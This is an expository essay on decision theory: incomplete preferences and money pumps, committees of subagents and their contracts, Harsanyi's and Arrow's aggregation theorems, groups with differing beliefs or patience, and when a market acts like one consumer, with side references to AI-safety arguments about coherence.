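Whether each self has a veto depends on the axioms. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) drops transitivity as well as completeness, and represents the agent as a set of coalitions of "selves". The agent finds p at least as good as q when every coalition contains at least one self who does. If the preferences are continuous and transitive, each coalition can be a single self, so every self has a veto. If they are continuous and complete but perhaps not transitive, any two coalitions must share a self. Majority rule among three company directors is an example, with each pair of directors as a coalition. Every pair contains a supporter of a plan exactly when at least two of the three directors support it, and majority preferences can be cyclic.

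The committee is therefore an as-if representation, just as a single utility function is in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. An agent might fail to rank two options for many other reasons. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions unclear properties, lack of time and the effort of computation. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) lists multiple selves as one source among several, along with uncertainty about one's own tastes and how the choice is framed. An observer may also not know enough about the person's preferences.

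Wentworth suggests that humans contain something like a real committee. He bets that an AI that scanned a whole human brain to work out what the person wants would find several optimisers negotiating with each other rather than just one, although he expects neither picture to be complete. In the comments on his post, one reader proposed that only subagents strong enough to block a particular decision have a veto over it. Another pointed out that people with weak wills seem to have groups of subagents fighting for control, which is not how a committee with vetoes behaves. We would need evidence from inside the brain to settle whether humans contain such a committee.

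An agent's incomplete preferences might not last as long if it contains a real committee, because the members could make deals with each other that remove the gaps. This can't happen if the agent only behaves as if it were a committee.

### A money pump for missing preferences

Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), compares a Fabergé egg with a long-lost wedding album. Suppose you have no preference between them, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. You own the egg and the dollar. A trader offers you the album for both, and you might accept because you have no preference against the swap. The trader then offers you the egg alone for the album, and again you might accept. If you make both trades, you end up with the egg but not the dollar, which is worse than what you started with. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997.

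Wentworth's committee would refuse the first swap, because it keeps what it has whenever it lacks a preference between two options. Thornley thinks an agent that lacks a preference is free to choose either option, so it could be money-pumped. But its preferences don't require it to make either swap. The scholar who paid the dean was in a worse position, because his preferences led him to make each trade.

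Thornley's proposed rule blocks the pump by forbidding you to choose an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg and the dollar, you may keep the album, but you may not take the egg alone. You are still free to make or refuse the first swap.

Thornley proves that this rule never makes you act against your preferences, as long as your strict preferences are transitive, you know which offers are coming, and you can reason backwards from the last one. The rule would be much less attractive if it sometimes did. Suppose you turned down A to reach a choice between B and C. Since you looked ahead, you wouldn't have done this if you liked both B and C less than A. The rule could make you act against your preferences only by forbidding B, because it is worse than A, and leaving you with C, which you like less than B. But then C would also be worse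 than A by transitivity, and you would never have turned down A.

An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming may still end up worse off. But that can happen to an agent with complete preferences too, and we can blame it on ignorance.

The rule has a drawback, which is that what you do now depends on what you have turned down before. Two people with the same preferences may both own the album and respond differently to an offer of the egg, because only one of them used to own the egg and the dollar. Anyone who thinks a rational choice should depend only on what lies ahead will reject the rule, and for them the money-pump argument keeps much of its force. This objection matters less if we want to predict what a capable agent will do, because such an agent can easily remember a few refused offers and saves money by doing so.

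The title of Thornley's essay makes a broader claim. Writers on AI safety often appeal to theorems that supposedly prove an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey concern which preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses from bets, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky gave as an example of a proof, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

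Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so, at least in the form he gives them, they don't apply to an agent that can safely leave some options unranked. This removes the main reason for thinking that capable agents can't have incomplete preferences, though it doesn't show that they will.

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) cites Thornley's rule in arguing that an AI can avoid exploitation without having preferences over every possible state of the world. One of its examples is a chess program that considers only legal moves and plays extremely well without comparing a win with anything outside the game.

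### Whether repeated choices fill the gaps

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves more general results for a similar rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, an agent compares whole plans and discards any that it likes less than another available plan. It may choose freely among the rest, except any that are worse than a plan that was available earlier.

Petersen asks for more than safety from money pumps. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a certain loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain, even where its preferences would allow it to. Wentworth's committee can be unexploitable without being opportunistic. If it starts with the egg and is offered the album for the egg, then the egg and a dollar for the album, it refuses the first trade and so never gets the dollar. An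 agent that follows Petersen's rule considers both offers in advance. It prefers the egg and a dollar to the egg alone, so it accepts the album, which it can then keep or trade.

The rule guarantees both properties for agents that make a new plan at every step, agents that reason backwards from the end, and agents that commit to a plan and stick to it. The results also hold under uncertainty, but for an agent that keeps making new plans, they hold only if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it.

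But perhaps the rule slowly turns the agent into one with complete preferences. Each refusal rules out some later choices. Someone who has given up the egg and the dollar must keep refusing the egg alone, as if she preferred the album. After enough such choices, she might act just like someone who has ranked everything. Petersen calls this *trammelling*.

Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices it may face. A mule that can't compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them. Once it sets off, we can predict where it will go, but it could have gone the other way. Similarly, an agent chooses a plan at the start from the plans its preferences allow, and carrying out that plan doesn't give it a new preference.

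In the comments, Petersen gives a case in which no complete ranking can explain an agent's choices. The agent prefers A⁺ to A and B⁺ to B, but has no preference between anything of type A and anything of type B. From A, A⁺ and B, it might choose A⁺ or B, but never A. Indifference between A⁺ and B would explain this, but an indifferent agent that prefers B⁺ to B would also prefer B⁺ to A⁺. It would therefore have to choose B⁺ from A⁺, B and B⁺, whereas this agent might still choose A⁺.

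Wentworth objected that Petersen had changed the subject. He argued that an agent following the rule first picks a plan and then acts as if it had complete preferences that match the plan, so all the trammelling happens at the start. Petersen replied that the same agent, faced with the same options again, might choose differently. Wentworth's point is good if we want to know what the agent will do once it has started. But a global utility function has to account for choices in every situation, including those the agent never faces, and by that standard the gap remains.

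Some trammelling does occur when an agent meets options it had not thought of. Suppose you chose the album over the egg and the dollar, expecting no further choices. Someone then offers to trade you the egg for the album. To avoid ending up with something worse than you could have had, you must refuse, even though you have no preference between the two. Petersen proves that no trammelling occurs if the new choices include only options you already knew about.

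He also proves a limit on it. Suppose the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many choices the agent faces, it will always be able to choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes, namely the best ones in each class. If every egg, with or without money, belongs to one class and every album to another, the agent will never have to decide whether the best egg offer is better than the best album offer.

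Few human preferences divide up so neatly. One dollar may not settle the choice between an egg and an album, but a million dollars probably would. The egg with a million dollars is then comparable with both the plain egg and the album, which aren't comparable with each other, so no such classes exist. A weaker result of Petersen's still shows that the agent can choose freely among options if it can't compare any two of them and prefers nothing else to any of them. So there is no general reason to expect the rule to fill every gap, though it could fill many of the smaller ones.

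### How the members could merge

By 2023 John Wentworth had changed his mind about committees, because the AI researcher Nate Soares had persuaded him that subagents would make contracts with each other, a possibility his first model had left out. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that such contracts turn the group into a single utility maximiser. Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make an AI accept being shut down gave them a reason to work out the argument.

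The two authors imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David accept a swap only if both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As with Sartre's young man, no utility function fits if we treat a missing preference as a tie, because anchovy would have to tie with both mushroom and pepperoni.

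The vetoes can make David and John miss gains. When they have mushroom, they turn down anchovy, even though they might later have been able to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. This is the same missed gain as with the egg, the album and the dollar. They could fix this with a contract in which John allows the first kind of swap and David allows the second. Their joint ranking would then be sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

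Whether both of them would sign depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose they get only one offer. With probability 1/4 they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and with probability 3/4 they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they stay with what they have, so David's expected utility is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3 = 2.5 and John's is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.25.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
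|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both drop their vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John drops his, and David drops his one time in three | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

Dropping both vetoes is very good for John, but it leaves David with 2.25, so he refuses. He would lose anchovy far more often than he gained it. They can solve this by making his concession random. If David drops his veto only one time in three, they still get anchovy three-quarters of the time, as before. The only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. They both prefer pepperoni, so each gains 0.25.

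Wentworth and Lorell argue that this trick works in general. Whenever a group prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third, its members can randomise their concessions. They get the third option more often if John gives way more, and less often if David does. They can therefore balance their concessions so that the third option stays equally likely while probability moves from the worse of the other two options to the better one.

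They also prove that if a committee has no such set of three options, a utility function fits its choices. One can sort the options into groups so that the committee has no preferences between options in the same group, and these groups form a complete ranking. The members have a reason to keep signing contracts as long as doing so improves their position, and they will run out of improvements only when a utility function fits the committee's choices.

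This is a looser standard than Thornley's. Two times out of three, David keeps his veto after the draw, so he and John still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell can count that as a tie, because mushroom is now below both. But if someone then offered a slightly better pepperoni pizza, David would veto that too, which would show that the lack of preference was a gap rather than a tie. He and John would need another contract to deal with it.

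### What the merger depends on

The contract requires both kinds of swap to be possible. If nobody offered pepperoni for anchovy, David would have nothing to give John in return for allowing the anchovy. Gaps in an agent's preferences are therefore more likely to last if the agent faces only a few kinds of choice.

David and John must also have similar enough beliefs about which offers are coming. Let m be the probability that they will have mushroom, and let q be the probability that David drops his veto. If John always drops his own veto, David gains when q is less than 2m/(1−m), and John gains when q is more than m/(2(1−m)). If both think m is 1/4, they both gain from any q between 1/6 and 2/3.

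Now suppose David thinks m is only 1/20, while John still thinks it is 1/4. David won't agree to a q above about 0.11, and John won't accept one below about 0.17, so there is no deal. Wentworth and Lorell recognise this problem and suggest that bets or insurance might solve it. Disagreement can also help. If David thought m was 1/2, he would be happy to drop his veto every time. Shared beliefs strengthen the case for a single utility function, and parts of one mind seem more likely to have them than people in a group, because they draw on the same senses and memories.

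Enforcement also favours a single utility function, but it is harder to get. Suppose the contract is in force, they have anchovy, and the draw requires David to accept pepperoni. He would lose 1 by keeping his word. If nothing stops him from using his veto, John will foresee this and never allow the switch to anchovy, so the contract changes nothing. Courts can enforce a contract between business partners, but they can't make a dieter keep the promise he made this morning.

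Enforcement matters less if the members never have to keep promises. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a designer, evolution or the training of an AI system might shape the agent's preferences before it makes any trades. The members then don't need an agreement, but the process that shapes the preferences has to reward the agent for its results across many trades in which gaps in its preferences make those results worse.

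Bargaining is a further obstacle, because David would like q to be just over 1/6, which gives him almost all the gain, while John would like it to be just under 2/3. Wentworth and Lorell allow that a breakdown in bargaining could leave gaps in a group's preferences. Even if David and John settle on 1/3, each gains only 0.25, so the deal is pointless if they lose more than that in reaching it. A mind with thousands of small gaps might do better to leave most of them alone. Some people would also object to the deal itself. Sartre's young man, for example, might think it wrong to agree on how much of his mother's welfare he would exchange for his country's. The harder or more distasteful bargaining is, the stronger the case for the committee view over a single utility function.

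It is less clear which side foresight supports. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their model treats foresight inconsistently, because David and John think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they always thought ahead, they would value a pizza partly for what they could trade it for. A mushroom pizza would be worth a lot if many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas in exchange, and less as the time left to trade ran out. The contract would then need a policy that changes with time and information, instead of a fixed ranking of pizzas.

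An agent that can plan may not need a contract. In the comments on his article, Petersen attributes Wentworth and Lorell's result to the agent's short-sightedness combined with their assumption that it stays put whenever it lacks a preference. An agent with David's and John's utility functions could compare whole plans, including plans that depend on a random draw. It would reject the plan of always using both vetoes, because another plan is better on both functions. It would still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, and it would have no members who could break an agreement.

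Foresight helps the case for a single utility function only if the members agree early enough. Suppose there are two towns, the first with the odds given above and the second where David and John have mushroom three-quarters of the time and anchovy one-quarter of the time. In the second town, John is the one who should drop his veto only one time in three. No single ranking of the pizzas, even one with ties, makes both men better off in both towns than their vetoes do. For example, if they drop both vetoes in both towns, David is worse off in the first and John is worse off in the second.

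But if they sign before they know which town they will be in, and think each equally likely, dropping both vetoes raises David's expected utility from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2. They can then use the same ranking everywhere. Once they arrive, one of them would have been better off with the vetoes, but he will have to keep to the contract.

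## When many utility functions add up to one

If David and John drop both their vetoes, they rank the pizzas sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Adding their utilities gives the same ranking, with totals of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 0. The match is an instance of a theorem about groups in general, which the economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He wanted to base utilitarianism, the view that society should aim for the greatest total welfare, on the theory of rational choice.

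His theorem has three premises. Every member of the group maximises expected utility. So does the group as a whole, with the same probabilities as its members. Finally, the Pareto condition holds, so that the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

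U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

### Why the sum has to be linear

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Harsanyi used a Pareto condition about indifference, under which the group is indifferent between two lotteries if every member is. This follows from the Pareto condition about preferences, as long as there is some improvement that all the members would welcome. Suppose they were all indifferent between lotteries L and M, but the group preferred M. We could add a tiny chance of that improvement to L. Every member would then prefer the new lottery to M while the group still preferred M, which the condition about preferences forbids.

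Any lottery over pizzas gives David some expected utility x and John some expected utility y. Two lotteries with the same x and y are equally good for both men, and so for the group. The group's expected utility is therefore a function of x and y alone, F(x, y).

If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, David's and John's expected utilities are each halfway between their values for the two lotteries. Because the group also maximises expected utility, its value for the coin toss is halfway between its values for the two lotteries. The same reasoning works for any other odds. A function that always turns averages into averages must have the form c + w₁x + w₂y, where x and y are David's and John's expected utilities. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) gives a different short proof that separates two sets of points with a flat surface.

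The theorem relies heavily on the independence axiom, which prevents the group from valuing a coin toss above both of its prizes. People who think a group should sometimes toss a coin out of fairness reject the theorem because of this axiom.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so someone has to decide how much a gain for David counts against a loss for John. If David's weight is w and John's is 1 − w, the ranking above holds for any w between 1/3 and 2/3. Anchovy overtakes pepperoni when w is above 2/3 and falls below mushroom when w is below 1/3. The weights also depend on the arbitrary units of each man's utility function, so if we multiply all of David's utilities by ten, we must divide his weight by ten to keep the same group preferences.

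A weight can be negative if we assume only the indifference version. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, prefers that version because it allows for cases where everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, and the group may want the opposite of what the sociopath wants. The version about preferences never requires a negative weight.

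The second premise already assumes that the group has a utility function, so the theorem describes the form of that function but gives no reason for a group to have one.

### The frontier argument

A different argument starts from the weaker premise that the group's policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would make one member better off without making another worse off. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. They consider a machine that acts for several people, but the argument also applies to David and John.

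In the first of their two towns, where they have mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy three-quarters of the time, there are four simple arrangements:

| Who drops his veto | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| John only | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| David only | 1.75 | 2.75 |

Each arrangement can be plotted as a point on a graph, with David's expected utility on the horizontal axis and John's on the vertical axis. The men can also reach any point on the straight line between two arrangements by choosing between them at random, so the reachable points form a convex shape, one with no dents. Its upper right edge, the Pareto frontier, runs from (3, 1) through (2.25, 2.5) to (1.75, 2.75). The point for keeping both vetoes lies below and to the left of this edge, so some other arrangement is better for both men.

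All the points on a downward-sloping straight line have the same weighted sum, with weights that depend on the line's slope. If a ruler is laid against the frontier from outside, touching the shape without cutting into it, every point in the shape is on the ruler or on its lower side. The points the ruler touches therefore have the highest weighted sum. Since the shape has no dents, the ruler can be placed to touch any point on the frontier. Conversely, if both weights are positive, any point that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal.

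The men's random deal, in which John always drops his veto and David drops his one time in three, is the point (2.75, 1.5), on the flat side between (3, 1) and (2.25, 2.5). With the matching weights of 2/3 for David and 1/3 for John, every point on that side has a weighted sum of 2⅓. The utility function therefore allows their deal but does not favour it over the arrangement in which John makes all the concessions. The men have to settle on a point by bargaining.

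This gives a group a reason to act as if it had one utility function, provided its members can choose a policy at the start, randomise, and hold each other to the result. A group that can't enforce agreements may stay well inside the frontier.

### When only rankings are available

Each of the three company directors has consistent preferences, but their majority votes form a cycle, so the board's preferences are inconsistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In the mid-twentieth century, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting.

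Arrow considered methods for turning members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required a method to work for any rankings the members might have, to always produce a complete and transitive group ranking, and to respect the Pareto condition. He also required *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each member ranks X against Y. This condition is different from the independence axiom for lotteries. Arrow proved that the only methods that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular member's strict preferences.

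Utilities contain information that rankings lack. Suppose the directors' utilities are as follows:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Second director | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Third director | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 13 |

Each director ranks the plans as before, but the totals put Y first, X second and Z last, with no circle. Two of the three directors still prefer X to Y, but they would gain only 2 and 4 from a switch to X, while the second director would lose 10.

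Knowing the sizes of these gaps would not be enough to escape Arrow's result, because each director's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying the first director's utilities by ten, for example, makes X beat Y by 104 to 90. To add the utilities, the board must also decide how many of one director's units equal one of another's, and Arrow's conditions don't allow that comparison. Harsanyi's theorem also concerns a single group with fixed preferences, whereas Arrow wanted one method that would work for every possible group.

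The economist David Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames Arrow's requirement on the influence of logical positivism, a philosophy whose followers distrusted claims nobody could test by observation. He considers the independence of irrelevant alternatives an unfortunate condition to impose on an ethical method, and thinks economists were wrong to treat Arrow's theorem as a disturbing paradox. That seems right for a group whose members can compare their gains and losses, as couples and business partners do. But strangers may exaggerate how much they care, so their rankings may be the only usable information.

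### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show what can go wrong otherwise by describing two gentlemen who may fight a duel. For each man, winning has a utility of 1, calling off the duel 0, and losing, which is fatal, −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so his expected utility from fighting is at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, and both prefer to fight.

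The Pareto condition implies that the pair must prefer the duel too. But their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so if the two men count equally, the duel is a bad idea whatever probability the pair assigns to each man's winning.

There is a general reason for the conflict. With different beliefs, a version of Harsanyi's argument still leads to a weighted sum, but each member's expected utility now comes from that member's own probabilities. The contribution of a state s to the sum is

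w₁P₁(s)u₁ + w₂P₂(s)u₂.

For the group to be an expected utility maximiser, this must equal P(s)U in every state, with one probability function P and one utility function U. The members' utilities would have to be combined in the same proportions in every state, but the proportions are w₁P₁(s) to w₂P₂(s), which vary from state to state if the members' beliefs differ. In the duel, they are 85 to 15 in the state where the first gentleman would win and 15 to 85 in the other. If the members' utilities also differ, the only way to remove the variation is to set one weight to zero, which makes the other member a dictator.

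Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish reached this conclusion in 1989 for two people who differ in both their beliefs and their utilities. Their later paper, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, allowed the utility of a prize to depend on the state of the world, as the value of an umbrella depends on the weather, but the conditions for a compromise were still very restrictive.

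Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) proves a similar result for larger groups within Savage's theory. Under the Pareto condition used here, the only solutions are dictatorships. Under a stronger condition, which requires the group to prefer an option whenever some members prefer it and none objects, even dictatorship fails. Both results assume that no member's beliefs or utilities are a kind of blend of the others'. Without that assumption, compromises sometimes exist.

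Letting the group or its members depart from expected utility doesn't seem to help. Zuber (2015) studied a wide class of preferences under uncertainty and found that consistent aggregation is impossible unless the members and the decision-maker all maximise expected utility and have the same beliefs.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that one form of the Pareto condition can still conflict with respecting people's tastes when all members share the same *range* of probabilities instead of a single figure. Presumably, people with different tastes can still rely on different parts of the range.

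### Changing the Pareto condition

The duellists agree that they should fight, but only because their opposite tastes and opposite beliefs cancel out. Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) points out that his diagnosis suggests weakening the Pareto condition to exclude such cases.

Gilboa and colleagues apply the condition only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. A bet on a fair coin would count, but the duel would not. They prove that if a group respects its members' shared indifference in these cases, then its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the pair gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning and prefers to call the duel off.

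They claim only that society shouldn't count the men's agreement as a reason in favour of the duel, not that anyone should stop it. This is a sensible standard for a government weighing its citizens' interests, but two people deciding whether to form a group might well reject it, because the group could turn down something that each of them confidently expects to benefit from.

Another drawback of averaging probabilities is that the group's beliefs depend on whether it averages before or after learning from evidence. Suppose one member gives a theory a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. They then see evidence that is four times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. If the group averages first, it starts at 0.5 and updates to 0.8. If the members update first, they move to about 0.94 and 0.5, which average to about 0.72.

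Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, requires the group to update its beliefs properly as well as maximise expected utility. Only one family of rules meets both requirements along with a minimal version of the Pareto condition and a continuity condition. These rules still add utilities, but they combine beliefs by multiplying them in a geometric average. In the example, the members' odds on the theory start at 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, and the geometric average is 1 to 1. After the evidence, their odds are 16 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the geometric average is 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. The group gets the same result if it combines the members' beliefs first and then updates on the evidence.

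### Letting the weights follow the evidence

Critch and Russell keep the full Pareto condition and give up fixed weights. They imagine Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each assigns a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

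A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. Once it has seen the cake, the only question is how much Alice's share counts against Bob's. It will give everything to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, everything to Bob if her weight is below 1/3, and half to each if her weight is in between. The colour makes no difference. (At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 it is indifferent between two of these options, but even by using the colour to break ties it can't give both of them 27.)

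The solution is to multiply each member's initial weight by the probability that the member gave to what the robot went on to observe:

new weight of member i ∝ wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations).

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose two people start with weights of 0.5 each, and one forecasts rain with probability 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. If it rains, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing each product by their total, 0.5, gives the new weights, 0.8 and 0.2. After a second rainy day with the same forecasts, the weights are about 0.94 and 0.06. In the cake example, if the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9, which is above 2/3, so she gets all of it.

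Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if it follows this rule for some initial weights. The policy must also use each person's own beliefs, updated on the evidence, to estimate how well an action serves that person. Both people find the rule attractive in advance because each expects to be the better forecaster. In the rain example, each expects their own weight after the first day to be, on average, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If both people have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

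Under this rule, the bets that Wentworth and Lorell suggested for members who disagree about the odds are part of the policy itself.

A robot that follows the rule still, in a sense, maximises the expected value of one utility function. It chooses as if it believed that a hidden coin toss had decided whether Alice's or Bob's picture of the world is true, and as if it cared only about Alice in the first case and only about Bob in the second. The initial weights are its prior probabilities for the two cases, which it revises by Bayesian updating. But neither Alice nor Bob believes in this coin toss, so this is an as-if representation that we get by enlarging the set of possible worlds.

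Under this rule, someone who makes bad forecasts about trivial matters can lose nearly all influence over important ones. The loser of an implicit bet also has a reason to back out, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that the contract works only if the members still uphold it afterwards. They also assume that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but people often change their minds when they learn that someone else disagrees.

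A robot that served the two gentlemen by Critch and Russell's rule would arrange the duel, since each man expects to gain 0.1, but a group that followed Gilboa and colleagues would not. Which choice is better depends on whether the group exists to carry out its members' plans or to look after them, and decision theory can't settle that.

### Members who differ in patience

Members can agree about every fact and still fail to form a stable whole if some are more patient than others. For example, when a couple makes joint decisions about money, one partner might multiply a benefit's utility by 0.9 for each year of delay, and the other by 0.5. These numbers are their yearly discount factors.

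The couple can have a benefit worth 100 to each of them now, or one worth 135 to each of them next year. The patient partner would wait, since 0.9 × 135 = 121.5, but the impatient one would take the benefit now, since 0.5 × 135 = 67.5. Each would make the same choice if both options were delayed by the same number of years.

With equal weights, the couple's discount factor is the average of the two partners' factors. It is 1 for now, 0.7 for one year, and (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53 for two years.

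| Choice | Value of 100 sooner | Value of 135 later |
|---|---|---|
| 100 now or 135 in one year | 100 | 0.7 × 135 = 94.5 |
| 100 in one year or 135 in two | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.53 × 135 = 71.55 |

Although each partner's preferences are consistent over time, the couple's are not. The couple prefers 100 now to 135 next year, but prefers 135 in two years to 100 in one. If they plan to wait for the 135 and reconsider a year later, they will take the 100 instead.

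Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that if members of a group differ at all in their discount factors, any weighted sum of their utilities is biased towards the present. Every other way of combining their utilities that respects the Pareto condition is also inconsistent over time, unless one member is a dictator. In their laboratory experiments, people acted as planners, choosing payments for others who differed in patience. About three-quarters of the planners showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

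Jackson and Yariv suggest that the same thing could happen inside one person who has several motives. Pitis works through an example with two motives, work and play. A day of play has a value of 0.5 and a daily discount factor of 0.5. A day of work has a value of 0.3 and a daily discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two motives together gives these totals for four plans:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
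| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the totals will be the same, so playing one more day will again be the best plan. The person keeps putting work off and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

The person could avoid this by remembering that the day of play is already over. Pitis proves that if a whole ignores the past when it values the future, it generally can't maximise expected utility, satisfy the indifference version of the Pareto condition and keep to its plans all at once. The problem disappears if the motives have equal discount factors, or if the whole keeps one extra number for each motive to record how that motive's weight has changed.

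In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) make a related reply to Jackson and Yariv. They distinguish *time consistency* (sticking to a plan) from *time invariance* (ranking future options the same way at every date). A single person with a constant discount factor has both. A group whose members differ in patience can have either one, but not both without a dictator.

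To stick to its plan, the group must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year. After one year the couple's weights go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.45 and 0.25, or about 0.64 and 0.36 as shares of the total. Their joint discount factor for the following year is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.76. They now value the later benefit at about 102, so they wait for it, as they had planned.

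The couple's plan therefore has one utility function, in which benefits now count fully, benefits next year count 0.7, and so on from a fixed starting date. At the start, the couple would refuse to wait a year for the larger benefit, but a year later they would agree to wait. A global utility function can allow for this change by including the calendar date, but someone who knew only how the couple chose this year would make wrong predictions about next year.

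The weights shift so much that after ten years the patient partner has more than 99% of the total. That seems unfair if both partners have an equal claim each year. Millner and Heal point out, however, that the same choices result from giving the partners' *lifetime* utilities equal weights throughout, so we can't tell from the choices alone which interpretation is right. On the lifetime interpretation, the impatient partner has little say over the later years because they make up little of that partner's lifetime utility.

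Differences in patience raise the same mathematical problem as differences in belief, with future dates replacing possible states and discount factors replacing probabilities. In both cases, a fixed plan can serve all the members, but their relative weights have to change as the plan unfolds.

### Whether a market acts like one consumer

Economists often model a whole economy as a single "representative consumer" with one budget and one utility function. For this to work exactly, total demand for each good must depend only on prices and total income, not on who has the income.

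Suppose Ann spends half of any extra income on food, and Ben spends a tenth. If $100 moves from Ann to Ben, she spends $50 less on food and he spends $10 more, so together they spend $40 less. Total income and prices haven't changed, so a single consumer with a fixed utility function would have no reason to buy less food.

The economist William Gorman worked out in the 1950s and 1960s when this problem doesn't arise. At any given prices, everyone must divide an extra dollar between goods in the same way, however rich or poor they are. They may still buy different things with the rest of their money. In symbols, the highest utility that person i can get with income mᵢ at prices p must have the form

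vᵢ(p, mᵢ) = (mᵢ − fᵢ(p)) / g(p),

where f can differ between people, but g must be the same for everyone. Adding these up gives (M − Σfᵢ(p)) / g(p), where M is total income. This is the utility function of a single consumer who has all the money.

Gorman's condition is demanding, since rich and poor people usually spend an extra dollar differently. Without it, a market of perfectly rational people can behave in almost any way. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved this in the 1970s. Their theorem concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already have. A single trader's preferences put tight limits on how excess demand can respond to prices. For a market with at least as many people as goods, the theorem leaves only three:

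- Excess demand changes continuously with prices.
- Doubling every price makes no difference.
- The total value of excess demand is zero, because people pay for what they want by selling what they have.

For any pattern that meets these conditions, some economy of utility maximisers produces it, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero. Later work showed that this holds even if everyone has the same preferences, provided their incomes differ.

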